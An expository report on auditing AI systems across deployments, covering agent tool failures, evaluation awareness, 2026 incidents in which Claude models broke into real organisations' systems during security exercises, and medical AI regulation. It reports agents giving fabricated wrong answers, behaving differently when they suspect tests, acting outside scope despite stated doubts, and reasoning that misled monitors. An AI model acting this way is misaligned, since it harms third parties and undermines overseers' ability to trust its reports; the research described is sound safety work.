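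A tool can also fail after the model has called it correctly. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models 1,920 times on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, and introduced one tool fault in four fifths of the runs. Another model, which did not know whether there had been a fault, then judged whether the agent had treated the tool's reply as a problem.

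| Reply from the tool | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Sound reply | 26.8% |
| Timeout error | 91.6% |
| Error: tool unavailable | 91.2% |
| Error: unknown parameter name | 91.2% |
| Wrong value in the usual format | 58.8% |

The wrong values included numbers that were off by 20% to 60% and lists with a missing item. The 58.8% figure overstates how well the agents spotted these errors, because they also flagged correct replies. If they would have flagged 26.8% of the wrong replies anyway, they caught only about 44% of the rest ((0.588 − 0.268) ÷ (1 − 0.268)).

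The wrong values did not clearly change what the agents did to files and accounts. Agents given wrong values reached the same final state as in an earlier fault-free run 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs reached the same final state 63.3% of the time. But this comparison does not detect wrong numbers that the agent only passes on to the user.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) checked agents' final answers. They gave four models tasks with files, databases and web services, and each task could be solved another way if one tool failed. In one run, a faulty tool returned only half the rows in a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

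In a swap test, Kaynar and colleagues made the same call fail in three ways and left everything else unchanged:

| Reply from the faulty call | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Reported failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Statement that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

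Since only the reply differed, this is good evidence that incomplete data itself leads agents to give wrong answers. A tool that returns an error when it cannot find all the data is therefore safer than one that returns partial data. A company can change the tool in this way without modifying the model.

Stale data can also mislead agents. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, recorded an agent's run and replayed it with one tool reply changed. They asked five agents for the most recent population of India and replaced the tool's 2024 figure with one from the 2011 census. Three of the five presented the old figure as current, although the reply included the year. Retrying fixed every timeout for the weakest agent, but no remedy they tried helped much with stale data, because the tool returns the same old figure each time.

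Telling the agent to be careful helps mainly with visible errors. Kaynar and colleagues added an instruction never to invent a value, which lowered the overall rate of confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 13.7%. The rate for partial data stayed about the same (38% before and 40% after). Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every result, and they detected no more of the wrong values than without the instruction.

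The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the models from writing out their reasoning, confident wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Kraishan found that reasoning models mentioned problems with faulty replies 9.3 percentage points less often than similar models without extended reasoning, though they may have noticed some problems without mentioning them. Kaynar's result is more direct evidence about wrong answers because it compares the same models with and without reasoning.

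### A renamed field in a three-step task

Suppose the refund agent has to return the rest of an €80 payment to a customer who has already received €30. The new shop's order tool uses a different name for earlier refunds.

| Step | Old shop | New shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | `paid: 80, refunded: 30` | `paid: 80, credits: 30` |
| 2. Subtract earlier refunds | 80 − 30 = 50 | 80 − 0 = 80 |
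| 3. Send the money | €50, accepted | €80, accepted |

The old shop's tool left out the "refunded" field when there had been no refund, so the agent treats a missing field as zero. Every call succeeds without an error message, but the new shop pays €30 too much.

A removal test would delete "refunded" from the old shop's reply, and the payment would rise from €50 to €80. This shows that the agent depends on the field, but it doesn't show a mistake, because a missing field at the old shop did mean that there had been no refund. A swap test is clearer. The auditor keeps the order and prompt the same but replaces the old shop's reply with the new shop's. The facts haven't changed, so the payment should still be €50, and a payment of €80 reveals the fault.

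The test has to include orders with earlier refunds. If these make up 5% of orders, an agent with this fault will still handle about 95% of a random sample correctly.

Some agents would avoid this mistake. All five in Mazumder and Lia's study passed all ten cases with mismatched fields. A capable model might guess that "credits" means earlier refunds, but it might also take them for loyalty points. A short program that rejects replies with missing or unfamiliar fields would remove the need to guess, provided the old tool always included "refunded", even when it was zero.

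### Permissions, software versions and memory

A model may be unable to detect changes in the software that runs its tool calls. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) describes two versions of GitHub's tool server, which lets agents create repositories (shared folders of code). If a call leaves out the "private" setting, version 1.4.0 creates a private repository and version 1.3.0 creates a public one. A model that has read the newer version's description can correctly leave the setting out to create a private repository, but its code will become public if version 1.3.0 runs the call. Testing the model alone would not reveal this problem, but sending the same call to both versions would. Calls that explicitly set the repository to private worked in both.

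An agent may also behave differently when it has wider permissions. In Kaynar's main experiment, agents could not unlock files, and only 6.6% of runs with a locked resource ended in a correct answer. When agents could change the permissions, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. But at a real company, someone may have locked the file on purpose. An auditor who tests an agent with restricted permissions could see it honestly report that it has no access, and never learn that it would unlock the file if it could.

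An agent's memory can become outdated when its tools change. *TabAgent* (2026) tested a small classifier that picks suitable tools for an agent, partly from records of past use. The classifier depended on these records and hardly at all on the tools' names. With the original names, 79.3% of its top choices were tools that the task needed, and renaming the tools made almost no difference as long as their records moved with them. When the new names no longer matched the records, the figure fell to 55.2%, or 36.4% if the new names were synonyms. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent's own notes on how to call its tools can also go out of date, and that developers rarely check them against the tools' current versions.

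The harness can also remove information that the model still needs. Many harnesses shorten a conversation's history when it grows long. Yao and colleagues inspected 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a harness called Nanobot. In 38 of them, the harness replaced a tool's reply with a notice about the shortening before the model had seen the reply.

### How small errors add up

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 independent steps without an error about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 98% per step, the figure is about 67%. A new reply format that lowers per-step accuracy by one point, which is hard to detect in a test of single calls, can therefore reduce the success rate on the whole task by about 15 points.

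This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but errors with a common cause often occur together. For example, if a renamed field spoiled every step, but only for the 2% of orders that use it, 98% of tasks would still succeed.

It also assumes that agents never correct their errors. If an agent corrects a share *r* of them, the chance of finishing without an uncorrected error is (1 − 0.02 × (1 − *r*))²⁰:

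| Errors corrected | 20-step tasks with no uncorrected error |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| 59% | 85% |
| 90% | 96% |

The bottom row is close to the recovery rate Yao and colleagues observed for tool errors, which was 89.8% in their main sample. The middle row uses the rate at which Kraishan's agents treated wrong values as a problem. That rate is probably too optimistic for silent errors, because some of the agents' reports would have been false alarms and noticing an error doesn't guarantee fixing it. Recovering from a tool error also doesn't mean the agent finishes the task.

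Stronger models tend to be less affected by changes. In Yao's study, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76). Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, which was more accurate than their small open models, lost only 2.5 points on their harsher test. But some of the newest models still do worse in particular harnesses. In *ShellBench* (2026), which ran eleven models in five harnesses, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 53.2% in Claude Code, 8.2 points below its average across the five.

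A good recovery rate can also hide a tendency to give confident wrong answers. In Kaynar's experiment, DeepSeek-V4 answered correctly in 67.6% of runs with a fault and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 62.9%. But Haiku gave a confident wrong answer in 19.0% of runs, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's rate was 27.2% in the runs with partial data.

Kaynar and colleagues also tried monitoring the agent with a stronger model and some automatic checks. This lowered the rate of confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% with partial data. The monitor started only after an error message, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. Comparing the answer with the tool's replies would not have helped much either, because a total computed from half the rows is consistent with every row the agent received. If the database also reported how many rows there should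 be, counting the rows received would show that some were missing.

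## Models that respond to signs of being tested

Testing a refund agent in a copy of the shop also changes its surroundings, because no customer is waiting and no money moves. The agent may be able to distinguish the test from real use, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. This ability can depend on cues as simple as a placeholder customer name or a multiple-choice question.

An auditor can add or remove a hospital's token or a colon during a test and compare the results. Signs of the test itself are harder to remove because the comparison also takes place in a test, and they disappear when people start to use the model. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of the tasks it treats as real and in 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the test tasks, the audit records a rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, just over a quarter of the real rate.

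If a model responds to signs of being tested, every other test of it becomes harder to interpret. Suppose an auditor gives an agent wider permissions and its behavior stays the same. Its behavior may not depend on permissions, or it may misuse them only outside tests. Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones, as they did in several security incidents in 2026.

### Asking a model whether a transcript is a test

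The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model the record of an interaction and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live product, and the transcript's score was the share of "evaluation" answers. The AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores above a randomly chosen real one, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In all three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

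The real transcripts are a weak point, because published conversations come from many different models. Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions produced by each of the six. All the sessions were real, but the average score was 0.41 for those with Claude Opus, 0.53 for GPT and 0.60 for Gemini. A judge would therefore seem better at spotting tests if its real transcripts came from Claude than from Gemini. The model that wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none. Having the judge rewrite up to nine of the last messages hardly helped.

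Li and colleagues correct for this as follows:

1. Group the real transcripts by the family of the model that wrote them and by type (chat or agent).
2. Express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below its group's average.
3. Convert it back, using the average and spread of real transcripts from the judge's own family.
4. Add 90% of the original score to 10% of the converted one.

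Suppose a Gemini transcript scores 0.8 in a group with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so it is one standard deviation above average. If the judge's own family has an average of 0.4 and the same standard deviation, the converted score is 0.6, and the corrected score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78.

In six models, the correction brought the AUC closer to the figure from the judge's own family alone. It is surprising that such small shifts make a difference, and ties may be part of the reason. Five questions allow only six possible scores, so many test and real transcripts tie at 0.8, and a tie counts as half a success. Lowering the real one to 0.78 turns the tie into a full success, whether or not the judge can tell them apart. A company with its own records can avoid the problem by using real transcripts from the model it is testing. (The range of 0.76 to 0.89 is uncorrected.)

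Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound because a model that can say whether it is being tested when asked may never consider the question unprompted. That interpretation assumes the models answer honestly, which the study did not test.

### Reading activations and written reasoning

Another method uses a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, applied it to six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. In each pair, one prompt introduced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations across the pairs to get a direction, then used a *linear probe* to measure how far a new prompt's activations lie along it. At each model's best layer, the probe separated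 real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7.

This is a decoding test, like the one that identified the hospital from an X-ray, so it doesn't show that the models use the information. The chats and the benchmark questions also differ in topic and style, and the probe may have detected those differences instead. The figure is for the best of many layers, and at some layers the probe did worse than chance.

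Auditors can also search what a model writes for signs that it suspects a test. Heidari and colleagues had another model do this for 3,000 outputs from each of the six models, and at least 93.9% contained no such sign. The probe was a poor guide to which outputs contained one. Its correlation with the signs never exceeded 0.19, and directions chosen at random reached a higher correlation in four of the six models. The comparison with random directions is fairer than the correlation alone, because the correlation cannot be high when signs are this rare. For Olmo3-32B, where 6.1% of outputs contained a sign, even a perfect probe would reach only about √(3 × 0.061 × 0.939), or 0.41. For Nemotron3-49B, with 0.17%, the limit is 0.07.

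Larger commercial models mention tests more often, at least in scenarios that invite suspicion. In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be being tested in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned first, compared with 17.1% for an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Yet when asked directly, the Opus model was slightly better at telling these scenarios from real use. An auditor who relied on written reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the Sonnet model was better at recognising tests.

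### Cues in the format and the content

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain why. In models with fewer than five billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned obviously made-up details or the prompt's format, such as multiple-choice options. In models with around 12 billion, that share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons came from recognising a known benchmark or working out the prompt's purpose.

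The reasons a model gives may not be the ones that drove its answer. However, an attribution method gave similar results for two models from the Phi-3 family. The most influential 5% of the text accounted for about 70% of the evidence for "evaluation" in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one, so the larger model seems to have used more of the prompt.

Singh and Chaudhary then took 200 prompts that the models had confidently called tests and rewrote them to remove the features that gave them away. On average, the models called 48.2% of the rewritten prompts real. Adjusting the models' activations as well raised this to 70.5%. But a model that had just become more likely to answer "real" would get the same result, so the experiment needed some real prompts for comparison. With rewriting alone, the three smallest models called 46.5% to 59.5% of the prompts real, and the three larger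 ones 39.0% to 48.0%. Tidying up the format is therefore worthwhile, but with larger models the content has to be plausible too.

### Signals from the task and the environment

AISI distinguishes two sources of suspicion. The task may be one that real users seldom set, or the environment may be unconvincing, for instance because the tools' replies look fake. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separated the two with three sets of transcripts:

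| Transcripts | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| AISI staff using Claude Code, a programming agent | Ordinary | Real |
| The same tasks, rerun in a simulator | Ordinary | Simulated |
| Opportunities to sabotage safety research | Sensitive | Simulated |

The first two sets of transcripts differ only in the environment. When Souly and colleagues showed models one transcript from each set and asked which was the test, most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real use, and often cited the high stakes as the reason. Since most models had failed to identify the simulator in the first comparison, they probably recognized these scenarios by the task.

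One weakness is that Sonnet 4.5 produced all the real transcripts, while each model produced its own simulated ones. Li and colleagues later found that differences in style between models could have helped or misled the judges.

Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still be representative when the task itself makes the model suspicious, which may be unavoidable. If people also give the model such tasks in real use, it should be just as suspicious there. This argument is weaker at a site where sensitive requests are routine, because a model that sees them every day has less reason to suspect a test.

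The study found no confirmed sabotage, which is somewhat reassuring, but the models could tell that the scenarios in which they behaved well were tests. A company can adapt the study's first comparison by rerunning some of its past tasks in its test environment and asking the model to pick out the reruns. If the model can't, the company has some evidence that its environment is realistic enough for ordinary tasks.

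### Telling the model that it is in use

Simply telling a model that it is dealing with real users may not be enough to stop it from identifying a conversation as a test. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, using the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. When asked which situation they were in, the models still answered "evaluation" 15% to 55% of the time.

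Text in the style of AI researchers, with technical vocabulary and citations, raised the share of "evaluation" answers by 13 to 27 percentage points. Versions of the models that reasoned before answering also gave that answer more often, by 9 to 31 points.

Answers that contradicted the announcement were correct, because every prompt was a test. The question may also have suggested this to the models. Without putting the same question to models handling real users' messages, it is hard to tell how much of the 15% to 55% comes from a habit of answering "evaluation". The evidence for an effect of style is stronger, because the question was the same for both styles. An auditor who writes test prompts in professional prose adds a cue that customers' messages will lack, and can avoid this by starting from real messages.

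### From detecting a test to acting on it

To find out whether a model acts on its recognition of a test, researchers have to change that recognition and measure what the model does. Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of four models towards the "evaluator" end of the probe's direction. The models then scored 0.2 to 1.5 points higher on a 0-to-3 scale of how much they mentioned tests. The direction therefore affects what the models write, but the team did not measure whether the models also behaved differently. Li and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which strengthening or removing such directions changed safety-relevant behaviour. Those results are better evidence that behaviour depends on recognising a test than any decoding test, although strong changes to activations can make a model's output incoherent.

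A model may behave better than usual if it infers that somebody is grading its conduct, or worse if it infers that the people and systems around it are fake, since nobody would be hurt. An auditor therefore needs to record which of these inferences a model's output states, as well as whether it expresses suspicion of a test.

Researchers also disagree about why models behave better when they think someone is watching. One explanation is *scheming*, where a model hides its aims to avoid being retrained. Baek and colleagues suggest that models may instead be trying to please researchers, which could include misbehaving in ways that researchers find interesting. They examined GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, as it processed text written under monitored and unmonitored conditions. Internal features linked to ratings were 0.03 more active under monitoring, while features linked to getting caught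 were only 0.01 more active. But the latter were highly active in both conditions, and they conclude that current methods cannot distinguish the two explanations. Under either explanation, the test result would be a poor guide to how the model behaves when unmonitored.

### When the simulation was real

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during security exercises. It had found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and it disclosed a fourth in September. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional company's network. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The models were running without the security safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

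Anthropic first said that the models had apparently believed the outside systems were part of the simulation. It withdrew this explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what the models wrote about their beliefs.

The clearest case involved Claude Mythos 5. During the incident, the model described the evidence as simulated in 72% of its actions, identified it as real in about 1%, and did not address whether it was real in the rest. Anthropic later showed each tool reply from the incident separately to fresh copies of the model, and the copies judged 79% of the replies to be from real systems.

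Some of this gap is reasonable, because the fresh copies had not read that there was no internet access. Suppose a model starts with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each reply it receives is twice as likely if the system is real. After ten independent replies the odds are about even, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A good simulation could produce many convincing replies, so the replies are not really independent. But this run lasted almost 1,900 actions, and the model never systematically tested whether the systems were real.

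Anthropic then altered the evidence and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. With signs of a real system, the model said that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45%. An auditor who scored only the model's statements would have concluded that it responds well to signs of reality, while one who scored its actions would have concluded the opposite.

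The model did respond to a more explicit cue. When Anthropic added a line saying that the host was on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route in every rerun, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Timing mattered as well. In another set of reruns, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Position of the reminder | Reruns in which the model stopped |
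|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| Immediately before the decision | 90% |
| One step earlier | 55% |
| Two steps earlier | 45% |
| Three steps earlier | 40% |

A test that gives an instruction and checks only the agent's next action will overestimate how well the instruction works in a long task. A more realistic test would give the instruction at the start and let the agent work for as long as it would in actual use.

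### A model that responded to a different cue

Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that it was attacking a real company, which had almost the same name as the fictional one, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic tested what would stop it:

| Added to the record | Reruns in which the model accessed the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| Proof that the business had existed for years | 67% |
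| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An instruction from the operator not to access it | 0% |

When the model still accessed the system in reruns with the notice, it usually only read information. This model was responding to signs of permission, so an auditor who varied only how real the target looked would have found no dependence. Realistic tests therefore need to vary an agent's permissions separately from how real its surroundings look.

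An agent's behavior also depends on its options. A third model, used only for research inside Anthropic, began attacking unrelated systems after its assigned target shut down. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every rerun within four steps of losing the target. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to give up, but a fault in the test software kept it going. If an agent can stop at the site but not in the test, or the other way round, the test may overstate or understate how often the agent would behave this way at the site. The test should therefore offer the same ways to stop as the site.

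The models' reasoning can mislead monitors too. Anthropic checked whether one of its monitoring systems, which uses another model to review transcripts, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. This removal test is easy to repeat wherever one model judges another.

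### The institute's replay

*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a separate incident, in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model took out-of-scope actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the most serious run with simulated tools. In the original run, the harness had periodically condensed the model's history into a summary. The researchers edited this summary in up to 16 places to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four edits, when asked, the model usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers let it continue the task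 instead of asking, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. When they added a section that explicitly forbade the attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain line was enough to stop the original plan. Where the information appeared may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool reply, whereas the institute's edits were in a summary of earlier work, and Anthropic's reminders lost much of their effect within three steps. The two teams also studied different incidents. Placing the same statement in both positions in a single run would test whether position explains the difference.

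Other models, like Mythos 5, had a gap between their answers and their actions. Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question, and it was clear in just three models when they were asked only whether the target was real. An auditor should therefore watch a model do the task rather than rely only on its answers about what it would do.

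The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it suspected more often that its conduct was being tested. If so, some of the improvement might disappear in real use. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to be reliable.

### How to count misconduct in a simulation

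These replays were simulations, so a model that called them simulations was right. The same problem affects the security exercises that Anthropic built to reproduce the incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of its runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every run with such an action, the model had treated the systems or the people as fake.

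Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such conduct as important evidence, even if a developer argues that it doesn't count because the model knew nobody would be hurt. Their case is strong, because Mythos 5 gave the same justification when the people were real. But the percentages do not predict how often models will misbehave in use. Anthropic points out that the program running its exercises tried to provoke misconduct, and that nobody knows how often agents doing real work face an impossible task and unclear permission.

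### What caused the incidents

A mistake about the surroundings explains some of what happened, especially with the research model, which stopped its attack once it identified a real company. However, in reruns from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. A mistake is a poorer explanation for Mythos 5, which often went ahead in reruns where its output had stated that the target might be real.

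Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It also suspects momentum, because the models became harder to stop after a few more steps of their own work. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good conduct may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they could not test this without details of the training.

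It is also unclear whether Mythos 5 registered internally that the systems were real. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into ordinary language to examine 234 actions in which the model had called its environment simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the translation indicated that the environment was real. But the tool's translations can contain fabrications, and Anthropic regards the result as inconclusive.

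Anthropic looked for an explanation in training but found no single root cause. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes for recent models, but did not become more common as training went on. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

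## What regulators and standards ask for before a move to a new site

Researchers ran most of the tests described so far, often after the model was in use. A regulator could make developers or buyers run such tests earlier. As of late 2026, none of the main American and European rules and standards explicitly requires measuring how much a model's output changes when a cue is altered. Most call for evidence that the model performs well, and some call for a list of inputs too.

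The developer of a sepsis alarm could show how much it depends on antibiotic orders by deleting those orders from its inputs and reporting how many alerts disappear. Reporting the AUC, or stating that antibiotic orders are among the inputs, does not measure that dependence.

### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them in the United States. Its main document on AI is draft guidance published in January 2025 (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). According to Morrison Foerster (2025), the draft covers what a company should put in its application and how it should design, deploy and maintain the device.

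In the draft, FDA recommends that developers describe a model's inputs and how they selected its features, test it on data independent of the training data, and report results for patient subgroups. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* adds that FDA expects companies to monitor models after sale for *drift*, a decline in performance as patients or equipment change.

FDA also warns in the draft that imaging models can learn features specific to a scanner or clinic that have little to do with the patient's condition. Zech's team found this failure in pneumonia detectors. The draft mostly recommends more varied data and results by subgroup, which works for some cues but not others. Images from another hospital can expose a reliance on metal tokens, but they cannot expose a reliance on chest drains unless the developer reports results separately for patients with and without a drain.

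Another weakness is that the guidance was still a draft in early 2026, when FDA had the final version on the "B-list" of its agenda, which is for guidance it means to publish if resources allow. Even final guidance does not bind companies. Knobbe Martens quotes FDA's statement that such documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". Guidance still matters to a company that wants approval, because it indicates what FDA's reviewers are likely to look for.

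FDA has final guidance on the narrower question of how a company may change an AI device after approval. A *predetermined change control plan* describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. FDA finalised this guidance in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), and issued the current version in August 2025. RAPS (2024) reports that the 2024 guidance added a section on version control, which helps a hospital because a test result is useful only if the hospital knows which version of the device produced it.

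These plans can cover changes made for a single site, such as retraining a detector for a hospital's new scanner. Suppose a plan allows the retrained detector to be released if its AUC is at least 0.90. The old detector might have reached 0.92 by finding fractures, while the new one might reach 0.92 partly by recognising the emergency department's scanner. Both would meet the threshold, since models with equal accuracy can rely on a cue to very different degrees. A company could add a swap test to its plan, with a limit on how many outputs may change, but the guidance does not specifically require one.

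In September 2025, FDA also asked the public for evidence on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which metrics and data sources work in practice, what should trigger a reassessment, and how users' behaviour affects results. FDA said the request did not set out new expectations for companies. The questions mostly concern how to detect a drop in performance, which is necessary but only possible after the model has already made extra mistakes.

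The FDA comes closest to addressing shortcuts in the ten principles of good machine learning practice that it published in 2021 with the Canadian and British device regulators. One principle is that testers should consider "potential confounding factors", along with the patients, the clinical environment and how inputs are measured. An auditor could cite this principle when asking a supplier for a matched test set, although it is non-binding and doesn't specify a test.

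### The American disclosure rule and its repeal

Many decision tools in American hospitals never go through FDA's device review. For tools supplied with electronic health records, the most detailed disclosure rules came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health records software. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to show users 31 facts about it, often called a model card. These covered who built and paid for the tool, its purpose, its known risks, its training data, how the developer had validated it, and how it would be maintained.

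Several of these facts would have been useful to a hospital adopting a model from elsewhere. Developers had to describe how relevant the training data was to the intended setting and give the results of any external validation. They did not have to do an external validation, and if there was none, the software only had to indicate that the information was unavailable.

The rule required developers to disclose only some kinds of input on the model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists these as demographic data, social determinants of health (such as housing) and health status assessments. The list doesn't include antibiotic orders, so a developer could have filled in the card for an alarm like Epic's original sepsis model without mentioning them, even though they were the input that caused most concern.

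ONC has now repealed these duties. In December 2025 it proposed cutting 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revising seven, including the one on decision tools. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* would "fully remove" the model card from that criterion. The final rule, known as HTI-5, removes 14 criteria instead of 34, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. But it still removes the model card and the duty to manage a tool's risks. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, says this duty included monitoring for drift.

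ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets the rule's general effective date at 60 days after its publication on October 28, 2026. Nonalgorithmic's essay on the repeal, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), gives December 28 as the date for the model card.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. According to Reed Smith, its proposal had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software.

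On this point the commenters seem right. Someone choosing a sepsis alarm needs its validation results once, before signing the contract, even if doctors never look at them. ONC's figure of $1.55 billion in savings covers the whole rule, not just the cards, so it doesn't settle the question. The argument that FDA will ensure safety is also weak for tools that FDA doesn't review. But for an audit of which inputs a model depends on, the loss of the cards is smaller than it first appears, because they never included the effect of removing an input.

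The nondiscrimination rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A hospital can comply by going through a list of variables, but a list doesn't show how much each variable matters. It can also miss a trait that the model detects from another input. Image models, for example, can detect a patient's sex from an X-ray.

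### Local validation in the hospital guidance

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in September 2025, is voluntary guidance for hospitals, whereas FDA's is for manufacturers. It comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. It recommends that before buying a tool, a hospital ask the supplier how it was tested, whether the test data resembled the hospital's own patients, and whether the tool can be tuned or validated locally. After installing it, the hospital should keep checking its performance, more closely for tools that directly affect care.

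This would catch problems that FDA's approach can miss. The Adelaide hip fracture detector would have failed at Stanford on its original threshold, and one day of scoring old X-rays might have revealed that. But *local validation*, testing a model on data from the place where it will be used, still measures performance rather than which inputs the model depends on. At a hospital where doctors order antibiotics before the alarm sounds, the data for an ordinary local validation would include those orders, and the alarm could pass.

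### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest binding law covered here. It places its main duties on providers of *high-risk* systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, and AI in many medical devices.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The data must also take into account, as far as that purpose requires, the particular features of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used. A developer who trained a pneumonia detector on inpatients with portable X-rays would struggle to justify selling it to outpatient clinics. But the setting depends on the provider's intended purpose, so a provider that sells across Europe has to cover the kinds of hospital it sells to and doesn't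 obviously need data from each one.

Under Article 15, high-risk systems must be accurate and robust throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Inverted scanner images or a missing blood count could qualify as such inconsistencies. Altering inputs is the natural way to test resilience to them, but the article does not name this test. The article also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to limit the risk that biased outputs shape later inputs. A sepsis alarm would need safeguards against this if it retrained on patients whom doctors had treated because of its alerts.

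Two less prominent passages come closer to addressing which inputs a model depends on. One is in Annex IV, which lists what providers must document for the authorities, including "the relevance of the different parameters". The Act does not define "parameters". If the word means inputs, providers may have to state how much each one matters, but if it means the model's internal settings, the passage is of little use to an auditor.

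Under Article 13, the instructions for users must include any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. A provider that finds in testing that its detector misses collapsed lungs when there is no chest drain would have to tell buyers. This gives companies a reason not to test, because they could then say they did not know about the problem. The word "foreseeable" limits that excuse when researchers have already published the problem, as they have with chest drains.

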